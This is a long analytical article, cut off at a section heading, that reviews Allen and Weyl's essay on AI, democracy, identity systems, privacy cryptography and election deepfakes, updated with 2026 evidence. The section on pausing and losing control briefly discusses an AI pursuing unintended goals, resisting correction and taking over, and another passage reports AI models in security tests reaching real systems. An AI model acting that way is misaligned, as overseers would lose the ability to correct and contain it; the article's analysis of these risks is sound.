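# Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl's "The Real Dangers of Generative AI"

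## What the essay argues and how it differs from other accounts of AI risk

*The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, volume 35, number 1, January 2024, pages 147–162) is an essay by the political theorist Danielle Allen and the economist E. Glen Weyl on what systems such as GPT-4 could do to democracy. They see two opposite dangers: collapse, in which deception by AI could break the systems of identity, privacy and shared information that democracies need, and singularity, in which AI could bring social life under a single will. The obvious defences against either danger make the other worse, so Allen and Weyl want democracies to use the technology to rebuild their institutions.

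OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than a year before the essay appeared. Allen and Weyl call such systems generative foundation models (GFMs), which are large AI models that produce text, images and other content and have many uses. They leave open whether GPT-4 is a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. They think it is already clear that GFMs are getting better at large-scale deception and surveillance, and that they also give people, companies and governments new ways to plan and decide together.

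Allen is a university professor at Harvard and directs the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at the Kennedy School's Ash Center. The journal lists Weyl as research lead at Microsoft Research Special Projects and chair of the Plurality Institute, among other posts. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Allen and Weyl mention that investment when they describe how concentrated control of the technology is, and they later cite a Microsoft Research project as a promising use of it. These ties don't refute their argument, but they are relevant to their preference for building with the models over restricting them.

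Allen and Weyl both belong to a research network called Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality, or GETTING-Plurality. Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics launched it with Allen as leader, Weyl among the members and Microsoft Research among the outside partners, according to *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*. The network's first list of topics included the governance of generative models. The network is now part of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. The lab's *Technology & Democracy* page lists among its alumni several researchers whose work the essay draws on.

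### Collapse, singularity and the trap between them

A fair vote needs an accurate roll of eligible voters and a registration system that counts only their votes. Voters need to understand their choices, and people who want change need to find others who agree and make plans with them without much outside surveillance. Rights to speech, association and the vote don't secure any of these conditions on their own, and Allen and Weyl give two thought experiments to show why. If a deafening noise drowned out every voice, free speech would not produce a marketplace of ideas. If somebody could secretly make endless copies of people and their records, nobody could vouch for an election.

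Rights depend on technologies that let people exercise them. GFMs threaten those technologies because they gather information quickly, present it convincingly and take it out of the context in which it made sense (a loss of what other researchers call contextual confidence). Disorder follows once a state can't tell citizens from impostors and citizens have no shared picture of events to argue over.

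The term singularity usually refers to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that technical change will one day become so fast that it ends human life as we know it and escapes control. Allen and Weyl add a political meaning. They argue, as in the earlier paper "How AI Fails Us", that developers who aim to build one intelligence surpassing all human intelligence will inevitably concentrate economic and political power too. The single will that ends up in control could belong to a caste of engineers, a few corporations, an authoritarian state or a self-aware machine. Training costs so much, and developers compete so hard, that few organisations can stay in the field, which leads to what the essay's abstract calls "concentrations of democratically unaccountable power (both public and private)". This is dangerous even if nobody intends tyranny, because an authoritarian who seizes a handful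 of chokepoints controls much of what everyone else reads and hears.

For a government worried mainly about collapse, the simplest course is to put the technology under central control or slow its development. Central control concentrates power directly, and according to Allen and Weyl, slowing development does so indirectly by giving up the technical lead that democracies hold over autocracies. A government worried mainly about singularity can instead let developers release open-source models quickly and freely, so that no company or ministry has a monopoly. But fraudsters and propagandists then get the models too, which brings collapse sooner.

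Allen and Weyl argue that plural societies, their name for free democratic societies that rest on social diversity, have to avoid both disorder and tyranny, while autocracies need to avoid only disorder. In their view, autocracies fear damage to their systems of surveillance and identification, but a further concentration of power would not change the kind of regime they have. The framing resembles that of *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which Allen and Weyl cite. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only when the state is neither too weak nor too strong.

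### Plurality, and why defence isn't enough

Allen and Weyl's way out is a different model for developing technology, which they call plurality. It rests on three premises:

- Cognition, human or machine, takes many forms that nobody can reduce to one, and the best use of intelligence draws on that variety.
- Societies flourish when they can turn their own diversity to cognitive, cultural and economic advantage.
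- Technologies that people design with this in mind, to get the most out of human diversity, therefore offer the best chance of human flourishing.

If intelligence isn't a single scale, "surpassing human intelligence" is a muddled goal, and a company that spends billions on it is making a conceptual mistake as well as a political one. But a machine, or a collection of machines, could still outdo people at most of the many kinds of ability. So the premise that intelligence is plural works better as a claim about what developers should aim for than as a forecast of what they can build.

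Allen and Weyl then sort the possible responses into three groups. Retreat means relying less on digital communication and meeting more in person. Containment means detecting, labelling and limiting AI-generated content, usually with watermarks. Mobilization means using GFMs and advanced cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions.

Allen and Weyl argue that retreat fails because it leaves digital life to authoritarian regimes that want to tighten their control. Containment is weak in practice because malicious actors won't watermark their own fakes, so labelling works against them only if countries coordinate worldwide. It is also weak politically, because a strategy of defensive technology and regulation tends to leave development with the few companies that can comply, none of which answers to voters. Allen and Weyl also criticize the standard remedy for singularity, promoting competition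 and open-source models. They argue that it weakens the ability of developers in democracies to keep up with models from autocracies, and that it puts unregulated models into wide circulation. They think it could speed collapse, accidentally concentrate power, or both.

Allen and Weyl also consider concentrating power temporarily, as democracies have often done during world wars and pandemics. That works, when it does, because the emergency ends. The change AI is bringing is fast and very broad, and nobody knows how long it will last, so temporary powers would have no obvious end date.

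The remaining option is mobilization, which means building better systems for proving identity, protecting privacy and building shared knowledge to counter collapse, and creating new forms of public participation in decisions, including decisions about AI, to counter singularity. Allen and Weyl use history to explain why GFMs could help with participation. In ancient Athens, about six thousand people met to decide public business, and the real deliberation happened in the informal networks around the assembly. Modern states have millions of citizens spread over great distances, and their means of deliberating never caught up with their means of transport and production. A model that can talk with very many people, and put what they think into a form others can use, might in principle close some of that gap.

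Allen and Weyl include the qualification "in principle," and they need it. They never quite say that mobilization avoids the dilemma that affects everything else. If a city consults its residents through a GFM from one of a few large companies, the remedy for singularity depends on those most likely to benefit from singularity. If the city uses an open model, fraudsters can use it too. Allen and Weyl claim only that neither retreat nor containment alone can protect plural societies, so a good deal of containment may still be necessary.

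### The dilemma in 2026

Open models have tested this argument since 2024. Most are "open-weight", meaning that the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters and anybody with enough computing power can run or alter it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag hasn't shrunk steadily: Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at its release, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95. The true lag could be longer, because laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four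 months.

Open release does spread capability, as Allen and Weyl assumed, and a company's monopoly on any given level of it lasts only months. But open release does not spread the hardware needed to run the models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model themselves. This disperses power, but mainly to organisations with data centres.

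Recent reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks bear on the danger of collapse. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked" rise in such attacks across many sectors (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, 2026). Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers using AI agents to run software frameworks meant for testing defences. The agency wrote that costs have fallen largely because these frameworks are widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page had reported that the model GLM 5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks.

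This only partly supports Allen and Weyl. The NCSC named two possible routes, open models or illegal resellers. Resellers sell access to models that somebody else hosts, so keeping every model's weights private would have closed only the first route. The agency also stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that established security practice still works. Institutions that neglect basic security now have less margin for error, but that is far from breakdown. Hacking also only partly overlaps with what Allen and Weyl mean by collapse, which centers on deception about who people are and what is true.

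Keeping models in a few hands hasn't guaranteed order either. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in security tests during the summer of 2026, AI models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got through to real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If the largest developers can't reliably confine their own tests, central control protects less against disorder than the dilemma implies.

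Allen and Weyl treat open release as a choice for democracies, one that might lose them their lead over autocracies. They didn't anticipate that the strongest open model of late 2026, Kimi, would come from a company in China. Even if a democratic government forbade its own companies to publish weights, its citizens could still download Kimi. Spreading power does risk disorder, but no single democracy can decide how to balance the two.

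Allen and Weyl's own list of possible single wills suggests that autocracies also have reason to fear singularity. Autocrats want power concentrated in themselves. A company that surpasses the state in intelligence, persuasion and planning is a rival, and a machine that takes no orders is a worse one. Allen and Weyl write that further concentration wouldn't change the character of an autocracy. They are right about life for its subjects, but its rulers could lose power. There is a little evidence that rulers notice this threat. According to Martin, the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has voiced concerns about frontier AI similar to those of Western agencies, although those concerns are about cyber operations and don't show that Beijing fears its own companies.

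A weaker version of the asymmetry does hold. Autocracies face the danger too, but they can remedy it without betraying any principle they profess, at least when the company is within their reach. An authoritarian government can seize a domestic company or install its own people on the board, whereas a democracy that does the same moves towards the tyranny it was trying to avoid.

### Pausing, losing control and the Paris speech

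In March 2023 Allen signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Allen (2023) explained why in a Washington Post column, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*. Allen argued that a healthy democracy could govern the technology, put it to good use and prepare for the economic upheaval. On whether American democracy was healthy enough, Allen wrote, "I'm worried about the answer to that" (reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project). In a television interview summarised by the Harvard Kennedy School, Allen also spoke of misinformation, layoffs and AI's ability to impersonate anyone with a digital footprint.

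Less than a year later Allen and Weyl counted slowing down among the inadequate answers, which is partly a reversal. The argument that a slowdown helps autocracies also applies to a six-month pause, if more weakly, and the column's other proposals (outside audits of models, technical standards, regulation of the computing power behind them) are much closer to containment than to mobilization. But Allen wanted the pause to give democracy time to govern the technology and, in the column's words, "to experiment with using some of these new tools to improve governance", which is a form of mobilization. The two positions are consistent if a pause works only when people use the time to rebuild institutions. Allen and Weyl would have a stronger essay if they said so, because mobilization is slow and they don't explain where the time for it will come from.

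Allen and Weyl disagree more sharply with people who fear above all that humans will lose control of AI, and that a very capable system will pursue goals its makers didn't intend and resist correction. They see no real difference between a future under a small, uniform elite and one under machines that propagate themselves, because in each a single will organises everyone's life and self-government is over. That view is reasonable for a citizen who has no say in either case. It also usefully corrects the habit of worrying less about a disaster when people are in charge.

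The two futures need different remedies. The members of an elite are people who depend on others' work and obedience, and citizens can vote them out, sue them, tax them or refuse to serve them. Public input into an AI model changes the instructions it receives, which matters a great deal if the model follows them. If it doesn't, rules backed by a million citizens do no more good than rules written by five engineers. Technical methods for finding out the system's actual goals, and for stopping it, would help instead. The stakes may also differ, because a machine takeover might be permanent or kill everyone, whereas oligarchies fall and oligarchs need a living population.

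The best reply on Allen and Weyl's behalf is that before any system can ignore its instructions, people have to decide to build it, how much to test it and whether to release it. At present a few companies make those decisions while racing one another. Public control at that stage could allow people to demand the technical work needed to make systems follow instructions, fund it, or refuse permission until it is done. This is a good reply, and it makes concentrated power one of the causes of lost control. But it depends on the public choosing more caution than the companies would, and voters who want cheaper medicine or a lead over China might not. Even if they did, somebody would still have to solve the technical problem, so democratic control may well be necessary to avoid rule by machines, but it isn't enough.

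Allen set out the rival positions more explicitly in a speech at a conference on AI, science and society in Paris in early 2025. The speech responded to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, which was then closing agencies and laying off federal workers. According to the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, Allen saw in DOGE the ideology of neoreaction, or extreme corporate libertarianism, which divides people into the talented and the untalented, measures talent by innovation and corporate success, and would replace nation states with corporate ones. Allen called a milder alternative "effective altruism or synthetic technocracy". Under it, the technology elite still accumulates the wealth and companies keep the technical capacity, but the state looks after those who lose out, for example with a universal basic income. Allen objects that people need more than a material safety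 net. They also want to be free, to associate as equals and to be productive in their own way. Allen favours plurality, which would start from people's varied talents and design technology to complement them.

Effective altruists would hardly recognise themselves in this description. They describe effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and much of their effort goes to causes unrelated to who owns AI, such as malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. Neither a basic income nor corporate control of technology is a doctrine of theirs. Many of those who work on AI want governments to restrain the leading companies, and some supported the same pause that Allen did. Allen could fairly answer that technology fortunes have paid for much of the movement, and that ranking the world's problems by expert estimate leaves the public little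 to do. That criticism has force, and "technocracy" is a reasonable word for it, but it concerns how effective altruists make decisions. The economic arrangement Allen describes, with companies in charge and a stipend for everyone else, is closer to what some technology executives have proposed, and the label groups people who fear losing control of AI with the companies they want to restrain.

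## Identity and privacy when AI can imitate people

A democracy promises its citizens equal rights, so it has to be able to identify them. Allen later told Gultasli, in the interview *Prof. Allen*, that "the collapse of identity systems" could lead to collapse, as could misinformation and deepfakes. In the essay, this threat extends to privacy, because people prove who they are partly with information that nobody else is supposed to know.

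Contextual confidence connects identity and privacy. In *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) define the context of a message as its who, why, where, when and how, as distinct from its content. People have contextual confidence when they can both identify the context of a communication and protect it from reuse outside that context. A parent who can't tell whether the caller asking for money is really their child is unable to identify the context. If a protest group's private chat ends up in a police file, the group has lost the ability to protect its messages from reuse.

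Jain and colleagues built on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as contextual integrity, which holds that information is private when it moves according to the norms of the setting where somebody shared it. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer. Nissenbaum's test applies to a single flow of information, and Jain and colleagues use the term "contextual confidence" to describe a whole environment in which people can expect few violations.

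### Three ways to prove who you are

Identity checks usually combine what you are (biometrics such as fingerprints), what you know (secrets) and what you have (documents and keys). Allen and Weyl expect GFMs to do little damage to biometrics taken directly from a person, or to physical keys that can't be copied. They expect serious damage to checks that rely on reproductions, such as an image of a driving licence or passport. They also note that imitations of faces and voices are becoming cheaper and more convincing. So a fingerprint taken at a counter is still a fairly safe way to identify someone, unlike a face on a video call.

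Officials who stop trusting images may rely more on secrets, but GFMs can also make secrets easier to uncover. Allen and Weyl write that most of us would expect Sherlock Holmes to guess the name of our primary school. If GFMs give anyone that skill for very little money, the name is no longer a secret. This would also weaken privacy in general, which has depended on few people being skilled enough to work out what others are hiding. Opposition groups are especially exposed because they need to plan in private.

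This part of the argument has held up well. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time, and each attempt cost $1 to $4. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Lermen and colleagues note that a good investigator would use the same clues, so they attribute the change to lower cost rather than greater skill, which is almost exactly what Allen and Weyl predicted.

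The 67% figure is probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Users who once posted their LinkedIn page may not have been careful about anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues warn that the profiles they tested were easier to identify than most. But they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar in real attacks. At $4 each, a government could use such a system on 10,000 pseudonymous critics for $40,000. If one in ten of the names it returned were wrong, the government would also go after people who hadn't written the criticism.

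Governments are already interested in this kind of work. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War clashed publicly over a contract that restricted, among other things, the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance, as the policy analyst Dean Ball explained to Mounk. Such a restriction protects dissidents only while the company insists on it, and it doesn't cover models the government can run itself.

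### The Social Security number

Allen and Weyl's main example of a badly designed identity system is the US Social Security number. They describe it as a compromise with Republicans who opposed a national identity number. Puckett, in *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), gives more practical reasons for using a number. The Social Security Board needed to track each worker's earnings, names were not unique, and the public associated fingerprints with criminals.

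The Social Security Board created the Social Security number in 1936 only to track workers' earnings. In 1943 an executive order required federal agencies to use it in new systems of permanent account numbers. The tax service adopted it in 1962, banks had to collect it starting in 1970, and states could require it for driving licences starting in 1976. The card was never meant to prove that its bearer was the person named on it. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a secretary's real number on a sample card, and 5,755 people were using it as their own by 1943.

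The underlying mistake is to use the Social Security number as both an identifier and an authenticator. An identifier tells one John Smith from another and can be public, while an authenticator proves that the person on the phone is John Smith and so has to stay secret. Americans give their number to employers, hospitals and banks, yet other institutions treat knowing it as proof of identity. As of 2004, 41 states displayed the numbers in some public records.

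Allen and Weyl warn that GFMs may soon make every citizen's Social Security number available very cheaply, by piecing it together from scattered sources. This overstates the technology's role, because Acquisti and Gross (2009), in *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, had already shown how to guess the numbers without any such model. They sorted the published numbers of dead people by state and date of birth, found that the digits followed a regular sequence, and used it to predict other numbers. For people born between 1989 and 2003, they got the first five digits right on the first attempt in 44% of cases, and all nine digits within 1,000 attempts in 8.5%. A spokesman for the Social Security Administration called the idea that they had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration", according to Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*, but the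 agency was already planning to assign new numbers at random, and began doing so in 2011.

A model cannot infer a random number from a birthday. It can only find the number where somebody has leaked it, and thieves hardly need help finding leaked numbers. Schneier on Security's *Social Security Numbers are Not Random* (2009) made this point about the original study, arguing that the numbers weren't secret and that anyone who wanted a million of them would break into a database. GFMs add the rest of the impersonation, such as the voice on the phone and plausible answers to follow-up questions.

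The example also gives a small reason to doubt the word "collapse". Puckett cites an official estimate that, well before GFMs, as many as 9 million Americans a year had their identities stolen. Victims suffered, but the country could still hold elections, partly because voting depends on the number less than banking does. Under rules from 2004, officials check its last four digits for federal voter registration only when an applicant can't give a driving licence number. An identity system can evidently be very bad for decades without bringing down the government that runs it, though easier impersonation would make it more harmful to leave the system unrepaired.

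### How to prove your age and nothing else

Allen and Weyl say that technology companies and security agencies already have a better way to recognise people, which is to look at many signals at once, such as friendships, purchases and locations. These are harder to fake than a single document, but collecting them amounts to surveillance. Allen and Weyl want governments to identify people just as accurately without the intrusion, using two cryptographic techniques.

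The first is the zero-knowledge proof, and their example is proving one's age. A typical system would work like this:

1. A licensing office checks your papers once and puts a digital credential on your phone. It contains your date of birth and carries the office's digital signature, which nobody else can produce.
2. A website asks whether you were born on or before 5 December 2008, and sends a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old answer.
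3. Your phone computes a proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature from the office, and that the date inside is early enough.
4. The website checks the proof against the office's public key. It learns that the answer is yes, but not your name, your birthday or the signature itself.

You can prove that you hold something without showing it, as a toy version of a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr illustrates. If your secret is 7, you publish the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23, which is 13. To prove you know the secret, you pick a random number, say 2, and send the remainder when 2² is divided by 23, which is 4. The checker replies with a random challenge, say 1. You answer with your random number plus the challenge times your secret, which is 2 + 1 × 7 = 9. The checker computes 2⁹, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 23, and compares it with 4 × 13 = 52, which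 also leaves 6.

The checker learns nothing about the secret from the answer 9, because they don't know which random number went into it. Bluffing fails because anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same starting value could work out the secret by subtracting one answer from the other. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the published value. For the age check, the phone also shows that the number of days between your birthday and the cut-off can be written with, say, sixteen binary digits, each 0 or 1. A negative number of days can't be written that way, so you must be old enough.

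Secure multiparty computation, the second technique, lets several parties calculate something from all their data without pooling it. Suppose three agencies want to know the total aid that a household receives. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each agency then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the household's total, and no agency has seen another's figure. The total can still reveal something, so somebody has to decide which questions the agencies may ask.

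Both techniques are sound, but they don't fully achieve what Allen and Weyl want. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a phone holds a credential, but it can't show that the right person is holding the phone. If the licensing office accepted a forged birth certificate, the proof will be valid even though the age is false. Answering a yes-or-no question about a signed date is also far easier than having a large model assess someone's friendships and finances while keeping them private. Jain and colleagues reported in 2023 that cryptographic proofs about the output of large models were possible but slow, and that methods for secure data sharing were relatively untested in practice.

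### Estonia, India and MOSIP

Allen and Weyl take their working examples from governments. Estonia offers its public services online, and people use a single digital identity to reach them and many private services, much as they might use a Google account elsewhere. Service providers can use government data with permission, and the law punishes misuse. Allen and Weyl credit the system with helping Estonia withstand threats from Russia.

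India Stack is a set of public digital systems built around Aadhaar, a national identity number. To enrol, a resident gives a photograph, two iris scans and ten fingerprints, and the authority checks that they aren't already in the database. They can then give their number and a fingerprint at a ration shop, for example, and the central system confirms whether the two match. Aadhaar has enrolled over 1.3 billion people, according to Third Bit's *Who Are You?* (2026). *Identity and Personhood*, a chapter of *Plurality*, the 2024 book Weyl wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, puts coverage above 99% of the population and reports that more than 800 million people receive a monthly ration through programmes that use Aadhaar. The Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP) offers other countries software inspired by Aadhaar. Countries including the Philippines, Morocco and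 Ethiopia have adopted it, and it had enrolled 100 million people by about 2024.

Neither Estonia's ID card nor India's Aadhaar gives its users the anonymity that zero-knowledge proofs make possible. Estonia's card uses cryptography, for instance to sign contracts, but it isn't meant to hide which cardholder is acting. Aadhaar gives a shopkeeper a yes-or-no answer, much as a zero-knowledge proof would, but the central authority receives the customer's number and fingerprint each time. The book that Weyl co-wrote is much more critical of this than the essay is. It warns that constant biometric checks give administrators an "unprecedented capacity to surveil citizen activities", and reports that activists fear for India's Muslim minority.

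Jain and colleagues were wary of such systems too, and they filed them under a different heading. Allen and Weyl borrow the terms containment and mobilization from them, but sort the tools differently:

| Tool | Jain and colleagues | Allen and Weyl |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks on AI output | Mobilization | Containment |
| Community Notes on X | Containment | Mobilization |
| Government digital identity (Estonia, India) | Containment | Mobilization |

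Jain and colleagues use "containment" for repairing bad habits left over from the early internet, such as not knowing who wrote something, and "mobilization" for setting new norms for situations that AI creates. Allen and Weyl use "containment" for tools that restrain AI content and "mobilization" for tools that strengthen institutions. Both divisions are reasonable, but because the labels cover different tools, the earlier paper doesn't support the essay's ranking of mobilization over containment. The distinction is unclear even within the earlier paper, where the summary table and the main text classify deniable messages (which a recipient can't later prove you sent) differently, one as containment and the other as mobilization.

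### Proving that you are a person

The personhood credential is the later proposal closest to the essay's spirit. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe a credential that shows a website its holder is human and reveals nothing else. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, after a check that includes an offline step, such as appearing in person. The holder's phone then generates a separate pseudonym for every service. A forum can ban a troll permanently, because the same credential always produces the same pseudonym there, but two forums can't discover that they share a member, even if the issuer helps them.

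Personhood credentials work only if AI can neither pass for a human offline nor break the cryptography. A code that AI can't break now may fail later, so any such system would need a way to replace it. People can also sell or lend their credentials. The Weyl and Tang chapter makes this complaint about Worldcoin, which scans irises to give each person one account. To protect privacy, Worldcoin uses the scan only at the start, so nobody checks later who is using the account. Personhood credentials would still make a fake crowd more expensive, because a fraudster would have to recruit real people instead of generating accounts by the thousand.

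Government identity wallets are further along. These are phone apps that hold official credentials and let users show only some of the information in them. A 2024 European Union regulation requires member states to offer one by the end of 2026. Adler and colleagues count the European wallets and British Columbia's Person Credential among the projects aiming at minimal disclosure. They also suggest building personhood credentials on top of digital driving licences.

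It is harder to say how much identity fraud AI has caused. Adler and colleagues wanted platforms to develop standard ways of measuring fake accounts, and noted that even the cost of ordinary online abuse was difficult to estimate. The experiments by Lermen and colleagues measure what an attacker could do, not how many attacks have happened. So the case for these credentials still rests more on what AI has been shown to make possible than on how much fraud is known to have occurred.

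### Surveillance and exclusion

The obvious worry is that a bad government could use a better identity system to do more harm. Third Bit cites the internment of Japanese Americans as something population registers made possible, and argues that current officials can't bind future ones. People with the most reason to fear a register may then stay out of it, and lose the political voice they would need to restrain it. Allen and Weyl acknowledge that national registers were abused in the twentieth century. They say this is why many democracies refused to build proper identity systems, and that the refusal backfired by leaving them with makeshifts like the Social Security number.

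They propose limiting abuse with cryptography and legal penalties. The penalties are the weaker safeguard, since a government that wants to misuse the data can stop prosecuting people for it or change the law. India's Supreme Court restricted private companies' use of Aadhaar. But Jain and colleagues point out that the government presented enrolment as optional and then required it for filing taxes, much as a pension number gradually became a national identifier.

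Cryptography could protect privacy better by avoiding the creation of records that a future government could search. That protection has to be built in from the start, and in Estonia and India it mostly isn't. Cryptography can also fail. New Design Congress' *the digital identity event horizon* disputes a 2014 claim that Estonia had seen no fraud in 12 years. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards that could let an attacker compute a card's private key from its public one. The government had to suspend the cards' certificates until their holders updated them.

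Neither safeguard does much about exclusion. One per cent of India's population is about 14 million people, and fingerprint readers may not work even for people who are enrolled. In a randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that requiring biometric checks for food rations did not by itself reduce theft from the programme, but cut benefits by 10% for people who hadn't previously registered an Aadhaar number. Allen and Weyl praise India Stack for suiting the conditions of developing countries but don't discuss such losses.

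Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, goes further and argues that online democracy shouldn't be based on identity, because every kind of digital identity leaves people open to exclusion, theft or coercion. Ford's alternative is the "pseudonym party", where people gather in many places at the same time and each receives one anonymous token. Nobody can collect two tokens, because nobody can be in two places at once. This method needs no register or biometrics, but it can show only that someone is one person, not that they are a citizen or over 18. It would also exclude anyone too ill, busy or frightened to attend.

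## Shared information: vTaiwan, Polis and Community Notes

Allen and Weyl think that citizens who can prove their identity still can't act together without broadly shared facts, values and ways of analysing a problem. They therefore think that losing these would do more damage than impersonation or lost privacy, and they expect GFMs to erode all three by giving each person different content.

They illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's 1995 novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the lower classes receive entertaining digital media that make it impossible for them to organise. The ruling elite reads identical printed newspapers, which helps its members coordinate their control over everyone else. Allen and Weyl conclude that unchecked content and lost trust could be as dangerous as censorship. They add in a footnote that authoritarian governments often prefer flooding the information system to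 censoring it, and cite research on the Chinese government's fabricated social media posts.

Two predictions follow from the argument, and they need different evidence. The first is that a message tailored to a person persuades better than one written for everybody, which researchers have tested fairly well. The second is that people who mostly read and watch tailored content lose the common ground they need to organise. Short experiments can't capture this effect because it would take years to develop.

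### AI in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared a flood of convincing fakes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 cases of AI use in elections for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They judged that cheap methods without AI could have produced similar content in the deceptive cases. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, is more alarmed, and cites a fake recording of a Slovak candidate discussing vote-rigging that circulated days before the 2023 election. Altman says only that it was "potentially swaying a razor-thin contest", and it would be hard to claim more without knowing whether the recording changed people's votes.

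The evidence also suggests that tailored messages are less of a threat than Allen and Weyl fear. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, found three studies that measured the effect of tailoring on people's attitudes, and none showed a significant advantage over untailored AI messages. In a much larger experiment, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues, mostly with one of 19 AI models. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to fill its replies with facts and evidence also made it more persuasive. More than a third of the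 change in opinion remained a month later.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So the danger may come less from private messages to each voter than from one persuasive model that talks to everybody and gets things wrong. That would still damage shared understanding, though not in the way *The Diamond Age* describes. The participants had also agreed to these conversations, whereas voters can end them whenever they like.

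By 2025, much political fakery was done openly. Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, called the fears about 2024 "rather quaint", since the president was posting AI-generated images of himself as the pope. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that campaigns and their allies had spent that amount on AI-generated ads for the US midterms by mid-October 2026, and that more than 80% of the ads came from the Republican side. The $137 million is a little over 1% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for political advertising in the whole cycle.

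Many of these ads put a Democratic candidate beside a polarizing figure such as Hillary Clinton, in scenes that never happened. Republicans also used AI against each other. One primary ad showed Representative Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen. That ad disclosed that it was AI satire, but the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reports that other ads disclosed nothing. The ads are mostly mass messages that show many voters the same fiction, which is close to the reverse of Stephenson's novel. The fiction can mislead voters, but they can discuss it with one another, and its target can answer in public.

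Private conversations are closer to what Allen and Weyl fear. Campaigns have been trying AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, while 68% were likely to use news articles. The Allen Lab's field report on the midterms, written by Hillary Lehr in late October, also covers voters' use of language models, according to the Ash Center.

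Safeguards against fakes were patchy too. When election-security researchers asked several chatbots for misinformation, they got realistic images of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). The tests did not measure how many such images reached voters. The full effect on the midterms may take time to emerge. Schneier recalls in *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) that the Trump campaign's use of Cambridge Analytica's voter data in 2016 became clear only in retrospect.

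In *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, also published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue that attention should now move from election fakes to slower harms. They predict that efforts to replace political communication with AI may erode representative government, that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the facade of democracy remains, and that the economics of media and technology may starve the remaining trustworthy sources of information.

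The concentration of power is the danger of "singularity" again, but the decline of trustworthy media is a different cause of "collapse". A town can lose its shared facts when its newspaper closes, even if nobody there has seen a deepfake, and better detection of fakes wouldn't help. The worry about replacing political communication also applies to Allen and Weyl's own remedy, since a legislator who reads an AI summary of what constituents think may stop talking to them.

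### How Polis finds agreement

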